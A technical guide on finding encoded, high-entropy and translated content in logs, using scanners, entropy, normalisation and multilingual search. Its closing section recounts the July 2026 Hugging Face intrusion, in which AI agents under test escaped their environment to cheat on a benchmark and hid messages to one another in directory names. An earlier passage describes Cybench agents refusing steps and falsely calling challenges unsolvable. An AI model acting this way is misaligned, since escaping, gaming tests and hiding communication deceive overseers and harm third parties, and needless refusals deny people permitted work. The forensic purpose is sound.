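An investigator with a folder of logs could sensibly run both. TruffleHog searches for secrets, so looking for an ordinary phrase would require a custom rule.

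Gitleaks, another free secret scanner, lets the user choose how many layers to decode with the setting `--max-decode-depth`. A value of 0 turns decoding off, and finding a key encoded twice requires a value of at least 2. It is best to set the number explicitly and record it with the results, because a scan without decoding can report no secrets in a file that contains an encoded one.

### Using a language model to suggest a decoding

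A decoding pass tries only the methods on its list, and a language model can help when none of them works. For example, the malware Akamai described XORed its text with the hexadecimal key BB and then encoded it in base64. Decoding the base64 for the word "password" would give eight unprintable bytes. Applying bulk_extractor's default XOR mask to those bytes, instead of BB, gives `4%773+6` and a space, which is wrong but could pass a simple plausibility test because it is printable.

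If the investigator also has the malware's code, a model may be able to find the key there and suggest decoding the base64 and then applying the mask BB. Ordinary code can carry out these steps. In bulk_extractor, the matching setting is `-S xor_mask=187`, since the program takes the key in decimal.

Asking the model for the decoded text itself is riskier, because a language model generates likely text and the correct answer may be unlikely. The string cGFzc3dvcmU= decodes to "passwore", but a model could easily output the more common "password". In a random access key, a wrong character would be even harder to notice and would make the key useless.

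Code can also check the result by encoding the output again and comparing it with the stored data. This works for base64, hex and XOR masks. It is less reliable for compressed data, because two programs can compress the same text differently, but gzip and ZIP files include a checksum that reveals most errors. Passing these checks shows that the program carried out the steps correctly, but not that they were the right steps. The output also has to make sense, because almost any XOR key passes the re-encoding check, as the wrong mask shows.

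Logs may also contain text that someone wrote to manipulate a model, so the program should accept only the names of known decoders and their settings from the model, and never run code that the model copied from a log. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used the language model GLM-5.2 to help decipher encoded payloads. If the final steps are in the forensic path, another investigator can repeat the decoding without the model.

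## Using entropy to find text that no decoder recognised

Entropy measures how evenly a stretch of data uses the possible characters. Encoded text that a decoding pass missed may have higher or lower entropy than its surroundings, so an investigator can use unusual scores to choose regions to examine, but can't tell from a score what a region contains.

### Calculating entropy

The usual formula comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon:

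H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is character i's share of the text, and Σ means adding the results for each distinct character. In "password", six of the eight characters occur once, and each adds 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. The "s" occurs twice and adds 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The total is 2.75 bits per character.

The score is highest when all the possible characters are equally common. That gives a ceiling of 4 bits per character for hex, which has 16 characters, 6 for base64 and 8 per byte for binary data. Long pieces of data typically score as follows:

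| Data | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|
| English in small letters, with spaces | 4.1 |
| The same English in hex | 3.3 |
| Program code | Around 5, depending on style |
| Prose in base64 | 5.3 |
| Random data in hex | 4 |
| Random data in base64 | 6 |
| Compressed or encrypted bytes | Just under 8 |

The two values for English follow from standard letter frequencies. Veracode's *Using Entropy to Identify Obfuscated Malicious Code* gives an entropy of about 4.18 for a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a Latin-like filler text, and 5.32 for the same paragraph in base64.

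English has a lower entropy score in hex than in plain text, and program code scores almost as high as base64, so one threshold can't separate all four. Many scanners look for runs of hex or base64 characters and use a different threshold for each alphabet. For example, *tartufo*, a scanner for leaked passwords and keys, checks runs of more than 20 such characters. A space ends a run, so ordinary prose rarely contains one that long.

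### Choosing a window

A binary dump has no convenient runs of characters, so investigators usually measure entropy through a sliding window:

1. Calculate the entropy of the first 256 bytes, for example.
2. Move forward by half a window and calculate it again.
3. Continue to the end, recording each position and score.
4. Join neighbouring windows with unusual scores into one region.
5. Try decoders on that region, or have a person look at it.

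*Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (2016) treats the entropy scores along a program file as a signal. The signal shifts where the file changes between code, text, padding and compressed or encrypted data. The position of a shift can be more useful than the file's average entropy, because a small encoded region hardly changes the average.

The size of the window limits the score, since a window of n bytes can't exceed log₂ n. Even perfectly random bytes score below 8 in a small window, because some values repeat by chance and others don't occur:

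| Window | Highest possible score | Average score of random bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 4 | 3.94 |
| 64 bytes | 6 | 5.77 |
| 256 bytes | 8 | 7.17 |
| 1,024 bytes | 8 | 7.81 |
| 4,096 bytes | 8 | 7.95 |

A threshold of 7.5 works for encrypted data in 4,096-byte windows but would almost never flag it in 256-byte ones. The larger windows can miss short payloads, because a 100-byte payload makes up only 2% of a 4,096-byte window and barely affects its score. A reasonable approach is to scan with both sizes and set each threshold by first testing it on random bytes.

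### Short strings

The same limit applies to short strings in logs. The entropy of a 20-character string can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits per character, so a threshold of 4.5 never flags one. The shortest string that can reach the threshold has 23 characters, all different, and only about 1% of random 23-character base64 strings have no repeated characters. Random base64 strings of 30 characters average 4.49, so a threshold of 4.5 misses roughly half of them.

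Encoded prose scores lower because its characters are less evenly distributed. In base64, "the password is blue" becomes the 28-character string dGhlIHBhc3N3b3JkIGlzIGJsdWU=, which scores only 4.01 bits per character. The base64 form of "password" scores 3.19. Searching for the encoded forms of a known word avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on entropy.

### Thresholds in secret scanners

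The default entropy thresholds in Yelp's scanner, *detect-secrets*, are 4.5 for base64 and 3.0 for hex. Yelp (2018) acknowledges that entropy checks can miss bad passwords because the method relies on secrets being at least partly random. GoDaddy replaced the separate base64 and hex scores in tartufo, which it maintains, with a single sensitivity scale from 0 to 100 (GoDaddy, *tartufo v3*, 2022). The change followed discussions about what the old numbers meant.

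TruffleHog has moved further from entropy. Early versions flagged random-looking strings, but *Introducing TruffleHog v3* (Ayrey, 2022) describes verification as the most critical part of the new version. When the scanner finds what looks like an AWS key, it checks with Amazon whether the key works. Entropy remains as an optional filter for unverified results, and Truffle Security suggests starting with a threshold of 3.0. An investigator handling sensitive evidence may need to turn verification off, because it contacts an outside service. A leaked key that has since expired will also fail the check.

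*Rare Not Random*, by the maintainer of a successor to Gitleaks, tests entropy on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real code. It compares entropy with "token efficiency", the number of characters in a string divided by the number of tokens a language model's tokenizer splits it into. Random strings have low efficiency because they break into shorter tokens than common words do. The password "mcjrx4" has an entropy of only 2.58, but its six characters become four tokens, an efficiency of 1.5.

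| Test | Share of flagged strings that were secrets | Share of secrets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of at least 3.5 | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Token efficiency below 2.5 | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Entropy, plus a filter for ordinary words | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| Token efficiency, plus the same filter | 80.4% | 95.8% |

With entropy alone, nearly four in five flagged strings were harmless, and three in ten secrets went undetected. The word filter removed most of the false alarms but couldn't recover the missed secrets. These figures come from classifying strings that somebody had already picked out, which is easier than finding them in a log. Some of CredData's labels also seem wrong, according to the post. Token efficiency also does badly on passwords made of words, such as "password123".

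### False alarms in AI data

Hashes and identifiers are probably the most common false alarms in logs. RangeForce (2020) gives checksums and commit hashes as typical examples. A commit hash, which identifies a version of code, has 40 hex digits and scores about 3.7 on average, well above the usual threshold of 3.0. AI logs may contain similar identifiers for every request, message and tool call. Base64 images and the encrypted reasoning fields that some AI companies return score close to 6.

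A string can score highly without being random. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of real code. Mishra's own scanner has an entropy check for strings that none of its other rules recognise, and it flagged a constant listing the characters that are always allowed in web addresses. A list containing each of these 66 characters once scores log₂ 66, or 6.04. Entropy ignores order, so an ordered list like this can score as highly as a random key.

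That was the only false alarm from the entropy check in the real code. Mishra's scanner as a whole had ten, or 0.034 per thousand lines, compared with 0.208 per thousand for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog. Many of theirs came from test strings in the repository of Mishra's scanner, which that scanner is set to ignore. Without that repository, Gitleaks had 12 false alarms and TruffleHog 27. On artificial test data with many harmless base64 strings, Mishra's scanner had 17 false alarms and the others had none. An AI log full of encoded images may resemble the artificial data more closely than ordinary code.

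In Mishra's tests, the entropy check also caught real keys that a faulty rule had missed. The rule for Google Cloud keys failed whenever a key ended in a hyphen, but the entropy check reported all of these keys, though with a lower severity.

Packaged software also triggers false positives. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on built JavaScript, which is how many web applications reach users. SecretFinder, which matches patterns without checking their context, produced 1,402 false positives, including file hashes and build fingerprints. TruffleHog produced eight, and the study attributes this low number to the tool's entropy and verification checks. Entropy can therefore be useful as a second filter even where it works badly as the main test.

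Weights fill most of a model file. In the BF16 format, one byte of each weight is nearly random and the other takes few values. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the file as a whole scores about 6.2 bits per byte. Base64 text can't exceed 6, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag all the weights.

### Comparing a region with what should be there

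A better question is whether a region has the entropy that its format should produce. For BF16 weights, an investigator can score the two bytes of each weight separately:

| Contents of the region | Low bytes | High bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 weights | Close to 8 | About 2.7 |
| Prose in base64 | About 5.3 | About 5.3 |
| Compressed or encrypted data | Close to 8 | Close to 8 |

Both kinds of foreign data are easy to see in the high bytes if they fill most of the window. The investigator has to start at the first weight, whose position is listed in the file's header, and compare similar layers with each other, because some layers hold values near 1 and have a different profile.

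*Rhea* (Kim, Hong and Mannan, 2026) measures how much a format check can help. The software it describes looks for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files or sometimes only small parts of them. It first runs a chi-squared test, which is related to entropy and measures how far the byte counts are from equal. In one run, the test flagged all 80 encrypted blocks but also 32,957 of the 67,336 others, a false alarm rate of 49%.

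This is partly because the window was only 16 bytes, and anything scoring below 350 counted as random. The text "the quick brown", with a space after it, fills a window and scores 336 because few of its characters repeat, so it counted as random. Another reason is that a compressed video made up 94% of the test files.

The software then checked whether the flagged regions followed the rules of their format. Text had to be valid UTF-8, compressed files had to decompress, and XML had to have a plausible structure. These checks removed every false alarm, and the software classified all 22 files correctly. The test was small, but the checks also did much better than entropy on a collection of 1,303 files.

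Format checks have gaps too, because PDF and ZIP files can contain arbitrary bytes without breaking any format rule. For images, Kim and colleagues needed a list of hashes of known good files. *Exposing Manipulated Photos and Videos in Digital Forensics Analysis* (Ferreira, Antunes and Correia, 2021) describes a similar approach in the forensic program Autopsy, which finds encrypted files by combining general entropy with tests for particular file types.

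For text fields in a log, relative entropy makes the same kind of comparison:

D = Σ P(i) log₂ (P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of character i in the text being checked, and Q(i) is its share in ordinary text of that kind. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) describes using this formula to find random-looking domain names that malware generates. An investigator can calculate Q from a few thousand ordinary user messages, for example, and read the checked messages with the highest scores. The software should add a small amount to every Q(i), because a character that never occurred in the ordinary messages would otherwise make the result infinite.

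Relative entropy can detect some encodings that ordinary entropy can't. ROT13 and one-byte XOR masks consistently replace each letter or byte with another, which leaves the entropy of English text unchanged. Measured against normal English letter frequencies, long English text has a relative entropy close to 0, while the same text in ROT13 has a relative entropy of about 1.1 bits.

### Cheap tests to add

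Three quick tests can remove many false alarms before anyone reads the results.

- **Characters used.** A 40-character string with only 0-9 and a-f is almost certainly hex, although all of its characters also belong to the base64 alphabet. Forty random base64 characters would contain no capital letter only about once in a billion strings.
- **Length.** Complete base64 with its padding has a length divisible by four. Some programs leave out the padding, but even then the remainder is never one. This test is weak by itself, since a quarter of all lengths are divisible by four and "password" passes.
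- **Compression.** Random data can't shrink below about 75% of its size in base64, or 50% in hex. Prose in base64 can, because some characters are more common than others and words repeat. The region needs to be at least several hundred characters long, or the compressor's own overhead distorts the result.

Compression can also detect repetition that character entropy doesn't measure. The 16 hex digits in order, repeated a hundred times, have the maximum entropy for hex text, 4 bits per character, but compress to a small fraction of their original size.

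GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* shows that a commercial scanner may need many conditions besides entropy. Its entropy threshold is only 3, but the string must also have at least 16 characters and two digits, and the program must assign it to a variable with a name such as "token" or "api_key". Lists of exceptions then remove hashes, identifiers and test values. These rules suit leaked keys, but they would reject a base64-encoded sentence in the middle of a chat message, so an investigator looking for other payloads needs looser rules.

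### Compressed, encrypted and translated text

Entropy is a poor guide to whether a region with nearly 8 bits per byte is compressed, and so recoverable, or encrypted. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) notes that .docx files often look encrypted in such tests because they are ZIP archives.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) found in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* that the entropy of encrypted data overlapped with that of most compressed formats. They trained a neural network on the full distribution of byte values instead of a single score. It was right about 82% of the time on 512-byte fragments and 92% on 8-kilobyte ones, where guessing would give 50%. Those averages exclude xz, a format that compresses very tightly, and the network did no better than guessing on xz fragments of up to two kilobytes. If the start of the region has survived,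 trying to decompress it is usually a better test, since successful decompression also recovers the text.

Entropy gives no useful signal for translated text. Spanish prose uses its letters about as unevenly as English prose does, so a message containing "contraseña" instead of "password" has a normal entropy score for a chat message. Relative entropy may show that a long message isn't in English, but it can't show that the message contains the payload.

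## Finding the same content in another language

A translated message contains nothing to decode and has an ordinary entropy score. Decoding may turn the numeric escapes in a JSON log back into readable Russian, but a search for an English word still won't match it. Base64 encodes "password" as one of three predictable strings, which a program can reverse, but translation follows no fixed rule. Two translators can correctly choose different words for the same phrase, so an investigator has to search for many possible wordings, or for the meaning.

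### One phrase in three languages

Suppose an auditor wants to find every conversation about an access key. The key itself is the same in every language, so an ordinary search for it still works. The words "access key" are harder to find:

| Language | Usual translation | Other forms that may occur |
|---|---|---|
| German | Zugriffsschlüssel | Zugangsschlüssel, Zugriffsschluessel, Access Key |
| Russian | ключ доступа | ключа доступа, ключи доступа, klyuch dostupa |
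| Japanese | アクセスキー | アクセス キー, ｱｸｾｽｷｰ, access key |

The German for "access key" is a single compound noun, "Zugriffsschlüssel". A case-sensitive search for "Schlüssel" (key) misses it because that part of the compound starts with a lowercase letter, and a whole-word search misses it too. People without a German keyboard often type "ue" for "ü", so the word may also appear as "Zugriffsschluessel".

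Russian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence. The word ключ ("key") has ten different forms, so a search for ключ доступа ("access key") misses без ключа доступа ("without an access key") and ключи доступа ("access keys"). All ten forms begin with ключ, but a search for ключ alone also matches исключение ("exception") and подключение ("connection"), two very common words in software logs. A pattern that lists the possible endings and requires доступа afterwards avoids these false matches. It still misses Russian written in Latin letters, where ключ can be klyuch, kliuch or ključ, depending on the romanization system.

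The Japanese phrase is a transliteration, which spells the sound of the English words ("akusesu kī") in Japanese characters. Japanese has no spaces between words, so a whole-word search for アクセスキー finds nothing in アクセスキーを削除して ("delete the access key"). Turning off the whole-word setting produces accidental matches, such as a search for スキー ("ski") matching the last three characters of アクセスキー. Chinese has no spaces either, and its wording varies by region. An access key is usually 访问密钥 in mainland China and 存取金鑰 in Taiwan, which share no character codes.

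### Accented letters with two stored forms

Like other accented letters, the "ü" in Zugriffsschlüssel can be stored as one character (C3 BC in UTF-8) or as a "u" followed by a separate accent (75 CC 88). The word takes 18 bytes in the first form and 19 in the second. Some Japanese characters also have two forms. パスワード ("password") takes 15 bytes if its two sound marks are stored as part of their letters, and 21 if they are separate characters.

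Normalisation solves this by converting text to one standard form. The usual choice is NFC, which combines a letter and its accent wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair. In Python, the command is `unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)`. The investigator has to apply it to both the keyword and the log, because either one may store the accent as a separate character.

Some AI software normalises text before a model processes it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, lists Unicode normalisation (NFC) as a step before the tokenizer. The tokens that such a model receives can therefore encode a word differently from the user's message.

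A stronger form, NFKC, also converts the narrow Japanese characters in ｱｸｾｽｷｰ to the normal ones. It loses some distinctions, such as that between "²" and "2". Any normalisation can also shift byte positions, so it is best to search a normalised copy and keep the original to record where each match is. Neither form changes "ue" to "ü" or converts between simplified and traditional Chinese.

### Labelling the language of each message

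An investigator has to know which languages a log contains before choosing keywords. One language label per transcript isn't enough, because both people and models switch languages partway through.

*Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of chatbot users who switch among English, Dutch, Spanish and Papiamentu, counts a switch whenever the main language changes between two consecutive messages from the same person. Some users switched after the chatbot asked a new question or replied in a different language, and others switched for no visible reason. An auditor who labels the language of only the first message would search part of such a conversation with keywords in the wrong language.

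Models switch too, mostly in the reasoning they write before an answer. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave several models the same 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English:

| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Share of tokens not in Chinese | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 4.28% | 0.6% |
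| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.38% | 0.0% |

The switches are frequent but short. At DeepSeek-R1's rate, a Chinese trace of 10,000 tokens would contain about 38 tokens of English on average, too few to affect a label for the whole trace. Many of QwQ-32B-Preview's switches were to English technical terms, so an English keyword can sometimes match in a Chinese trace.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested 15 languages and found that reasoning models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. With Arabic prompts, one version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The models also mixed languages more on harder problems. Their final answers stayed closer to the language of the prompt than their reasoning did, so someone who searches only the answers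 could miss other languages in the log.

The language of the reasoning can also be hard to guess. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. Most non-English prompts led to reasoning mainly in English, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mainly in Chinese. An auditor searching a Hindi conversation would therefore need keywords in Hindi, English and Chinese. This applies only to logs with readable reasoning, and some providers encrypt or summarise the reasoning.

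Wang and colleagues labeled the traces by splitting them at line breaks and running fastText, a language-identification program, on each line. They marked a line as unknown if the program's confidence was below 0.5. Most of those lines mixed several languages or consisted largely of symbols. An auditor should search the unknown lines in every language on the list, because skipping them would miss much of the mixed-language text.

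Labelling by line can still miss a few foreign words in an English sentence. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this pattern in a model called s1, which often quotes a phrase from a foreign-language question and then discusses it in English. At least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English. Labelling each word catches such quotations but makes more mistakes. Lin and Jurgens measured 93.3% accuracy, or about one wrong label in every 15 words. For languages in different scripts, checking the character codes is simpler and more reliable, but it can't tell German from Spanish.

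### Four ways to search

There are four main ways to search a log in several languages. *CLIRudit* (Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière, 2025) tested three of them on 16,389 French abstracts of academic papers, using 357,710 English queries. Each query combined three keywords from one paper, and the test measured how often that paper's abstract was among the first 100 results.

| Method | Cost | Abstracts found | Typical errors |
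|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the keywords | Very low | 70.6% | Wrong sense, missing synonyms and word endings |
| Machine-translate the text | One translation of everything | 83.2% | Mistranslated terms, different choice of English word |
| Compare meanings with embeddings | One pass by an embedding model, then cheap searches | Up to 89.5% | Text on the same topic that says something else |
| Ask a language model about each transcript | A full reading for every new question | Not tested | Inconsistent judgements, especially in less common languages |

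Searching the French text with the English keywords found 41.6%, because names, acronyms and some technical terms are the same in both languages. Translating the keywords can break these matches. The translation system turned "Goose Bay", a town in Canada, into "Baie aux Oies", which the French abstract didn't use. It also translated the surname "Beck" as "appel", the French for "call". An investigator can avoid such losses by searching with both the original keywords and their translations.

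Translating the text works better because a whole paragraph gives the system more context. Given an abstract, the same system recognised Beck as a surname. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of search across languages, describes the same trade-off, in which translating queries takes less computation but is more ambiguous.

Better translation would have helped only a little in Valentini and colleagues' test. Keyword search found 86.1% with the English abstracts that the journals had published, only about three percentage points more than with machine translation. Most of the remaining misses therefore had another cause, such as an abstract that used different words from the query. With a much smaller translation model of 75 million parameters, the search still found 78.9%. An auditor can run a model of that size on an ordinary computer, so confidential logs can stay on site.

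The third method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Access key" and ключ доступа should get similar lists even though they share no letters. Software usually compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The investigator either sets a threshold or reads the matches from the highest down.

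The choice of embedding model makes a large difference. The best one in the test found 89.5% without translation, but the weakest found 78.4%, fewer than a keyword search of translated text. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, 2025) compared methods on three other datasets and found that models trained for search across languages consistently beat keyword matching. Translating the documents first added little. The models' advantage over keyword and translation methods was greatest for less common languages and for language pairs with different scripts.

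Embedding a large log takes a lot of computing. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 1.5 processor-hours per gigabyte. They only had to do this once, because each new search reuses the stored lists.

These percentages would probably be lower for logs. French has plenty of training data, the abstracts are short, and 100 results are 0.6% of the collection. In a log of a million messages, the same share would be about 6,100 messages to read for each query.

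### A word list that missed refusals

A keyword list can fail even when all the text is in English. Dubois and colleagues ran AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and the agents did worse than expected. In some low-scoring transcripts, agents declined important steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. The researchers wrote a scanner to search the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

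The scanner found a few cases. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they saw that models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. For instance, a search for the three terms would miss an agent that writes "I'd rather stop here" and would match one that writes "sorry, wrong folder", which isn't a refusal.

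The researchers replaced the word list with a language model that reads the whole transcript and chooses one of four categories, from an honest attempt at the task to a persistent refusal. On 400 labelled samples, it chose the right category 99.0% of the time and scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal by writing one more clause in the instructions, whereas a word list would have needed a new set of phrases.

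Other languages add to this problem. "I'm not able to help you with that" might be "Ich kann dir dabei leider nicht helfen" in German, where three words separate "kann" ("can") from "nicht" ("not"). A search for a translation of "not able" would miss it. Searching for exact wording also fails when software rephrases text before a model receives it, so Chocron and colleagues match such text by meaning.

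A language model doesn't need a word list for every language, but its judgement may be worse in some of them. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) compared three models with human annotators on a similar task, deciding whether a response complied with a request or refused it. Agreement was usually above 85%, and consistently high for English, Arabic, French and Turkish. For Igbo, a Nigerian language, agreement was notably lower and varied more between models.

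*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether models judged the same material consistently across several languages. The models were significantly less consistent in languages with little training data, and neither a larger model nor multilingual training solved the problem. Newer models may do better, but few researchers have checked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned model judges, but only 33 used them in multilingual or less-resourced settings. Many of the 33 relied on a single judge.

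A high score in English is weak evidence of a scanner's accuracy in Igbo or Burmese. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing the model and its instructions separately for each language. To do this, an auditor needs speakers of each language to label some transcripts. If nobody can do this for a language, the auditor should record that the scanner's results in that language are untested.

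### Translated and reworded test questions

AI developers have a similar problem when they check whether benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. They usually search for n-grams (runs of a fixed number of consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both a question and a training document. K2-Horizon's developers began with matches of eight tokens and removed documents with a high overlap score. They found 197,149 matches, about 172,000 of which were nearly exact copies.

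The developers say of this check, "A benchmark item that was paraphrased or translated will not be found." Their training data includes question-and-answer pairs that software translated from English into nine languages, so it could easily include a translated test question. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes training data translated across 36 languages, also uses n-grams and warns that translated questions can escape detection and still raise scores.

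*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that an n-gram test of the models themselves detected training on the original questions but not on translated ones.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tested them in English. All four improved. Mistral-7B gained the most, going from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B gained the least, going from 55.3% to 58.1%. Of two tests designed to reveal memorised English questions, one did no better than chance on any of the models, and the other gave a clear signal mainly for the Llama model.

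Abbas and colleagues then asked the same questions in English, Arabic and French and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three. For the Qwen model, this rate rose from 9% before the Arabic training to 80% when the training included half of the translated questions. But for Mistral-7B, which gained the most in English, it changed only modestly. A model can also be consistent for other reasons, so the researchers treat the result as a clue rather than proof.

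Rewording causes similar misses within English. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training examples that had the same content as a test question but different wording or code, and ran several AI developers' published checks on them. No single check removed more than 6.5% of the examples. All the checks together removed 10.9% of the examples for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.6% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Searches that also match similar words help a little. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 leaked or possibly leaked questions that only such a search flagged.

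Looser matching finds more real cases but also more false ones. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, had two reviewers label pairs of training and test problems in mathematics without seeing the software's scores. The results below are for 146 pairs from collections that Xin had kept out of the first round of testing:

| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real leaks | Real leaks flagged |
|---|---|---|
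| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or shared wording | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| A combination of rules that includes a model's judgement | 98% | 98% |

The last column covers only pairs the software had already picked out as possible matches, so the true share of leaks found is probably lower. Many of the false matches were problems of the same type with different numbers. A search for messages about a leaked key would probably also produce false matches with harmless messages about keys.

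A threshold that works well for one collection can also work badly for another. With the cosine threshold at 0.90, 67% of the flagged pairs in this group were real leaks, compared with 22% in the first group that Xin tested. Results for the rules that included a model's judgement varied much less, at 98% and 95%.

Some developers now combine these methods. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check that uses two simple similarity measures to pick out possible matches and a language model to assess each one, which takes less compute than having the model read everything. The check removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total. An auditor could search multilingual logs in the same way, but the first stage would need embeddings that work across languages, because the model receives only the messages that the first stage picks out.

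## How investigators read the encoded payloads of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion needed several of these methods at once. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. During the test, copies of the models, working as agents, left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the benchmark. The agents left behind commands, stolen data and messages to one another, much of it split into pieces, compressed or encrypted.

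### Two sets of logs

Hugging Face published its most detailed account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its investigators worked mainly from two sets of logs. The first was the agents' own logs, which came from an outside code sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while stopping the intrusion. The second was Hugging Face's platform logs, which include records from the machines that process datasets.

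According to the summary of that account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, up from 1,135 the day before, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

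The agents had split many payloads into chunks and encrypted them. Hugging Face deciphered most of these with open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), particularly GLM-5.2. The summary doesn't give a figure for "most" or describe the payloads that weren't deciphered.

GLM-5.2 probably read the recovered commands and scripts to work out how the agents had wrapped each payload and where they had left the key. Ordinary code could then decrypt the payloads. The model almost certainly didn't break the encryption itself, because well-encrypted bytes can't be read without the key.

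The investigators checked their reconstruction by matching the agents' logs to shell commands and benchmark submissions, and then to the platform logs. If a decoded script sends a request to a server, and that server recorded the same request at about the same time, the two records support each other because they come from different machines. A decoded payload with no counterpart in the platform logs is weaker evidence.

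Willison (2026) quotes one of the simpler commands from the timeline. The command decodes a base64 block, decompresses the result with gzip and runs it as Python code. A keyword search can't find words inside the block, but it can find the command because the names of the decoding functions are in plain text. Searching a log for "b64decode" and "gzip.decompress" quickly lists payloads of this kind, though it also returns a lot of ordinary code.

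### Commercial models blocked the analysis

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and payloads, and the systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Analysis agents went through the full log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

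Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had similar trouble when they spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's cybersecurity filters hindered them at first. OpenAI then let them use its model GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and they call this access crucial.

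Hugging Face recommends choosing a model that can run in-house and testing it before an incident happens. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. Refusals can also be easy to overlook. If a script sends thousands of log entries to a model and treats every reply without a finding as "nothing found", blocked entries will look clean, so the script should count refusals separately.

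A model that accepts the logs can still misread them. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol because most of their transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers spot-checked the results but expect some errors remain. OpenAI's investigators also used AI to go through their logs, which numbered more than 7 billion according to SC Media.

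### Messages in directory names

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, the system they installed software packages from. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents left notes inside files in May, and from 8 July they put the messages in directory names instead.

A search of file contents would miss all of these messages. The command `grep -r`, for example, reads the files in a directory but doesn't search their names, and an empty directory has no files to read. An investigator can instead list every path with the Unix program `find` and search the list.

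Searches also miss some messages because of their spelling. Wijk and colleagues reproduce one that contains `TASK_IMPOSSIBLE_NOSB_BUT_RESEARCHING`. A search for "task impossible" fails because the words are in capitals and joined by an underscore. A whole-word search for "IMPOSSIBLE" also fails, because grep treats an underscore as part of a word. Ignoring case and replacing underscores with spaces in a copy of the list solves both problems.

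OpenAI gave the researchers a copy of the relevant part of Artifactory, which held about 20 million files and directories. Roughly 1.2 million of the names began with "zz". The agents used this prefix to put their messages first, because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. Wijk and colleagues searched for the prefix, then examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that those weren't deliberate messages.

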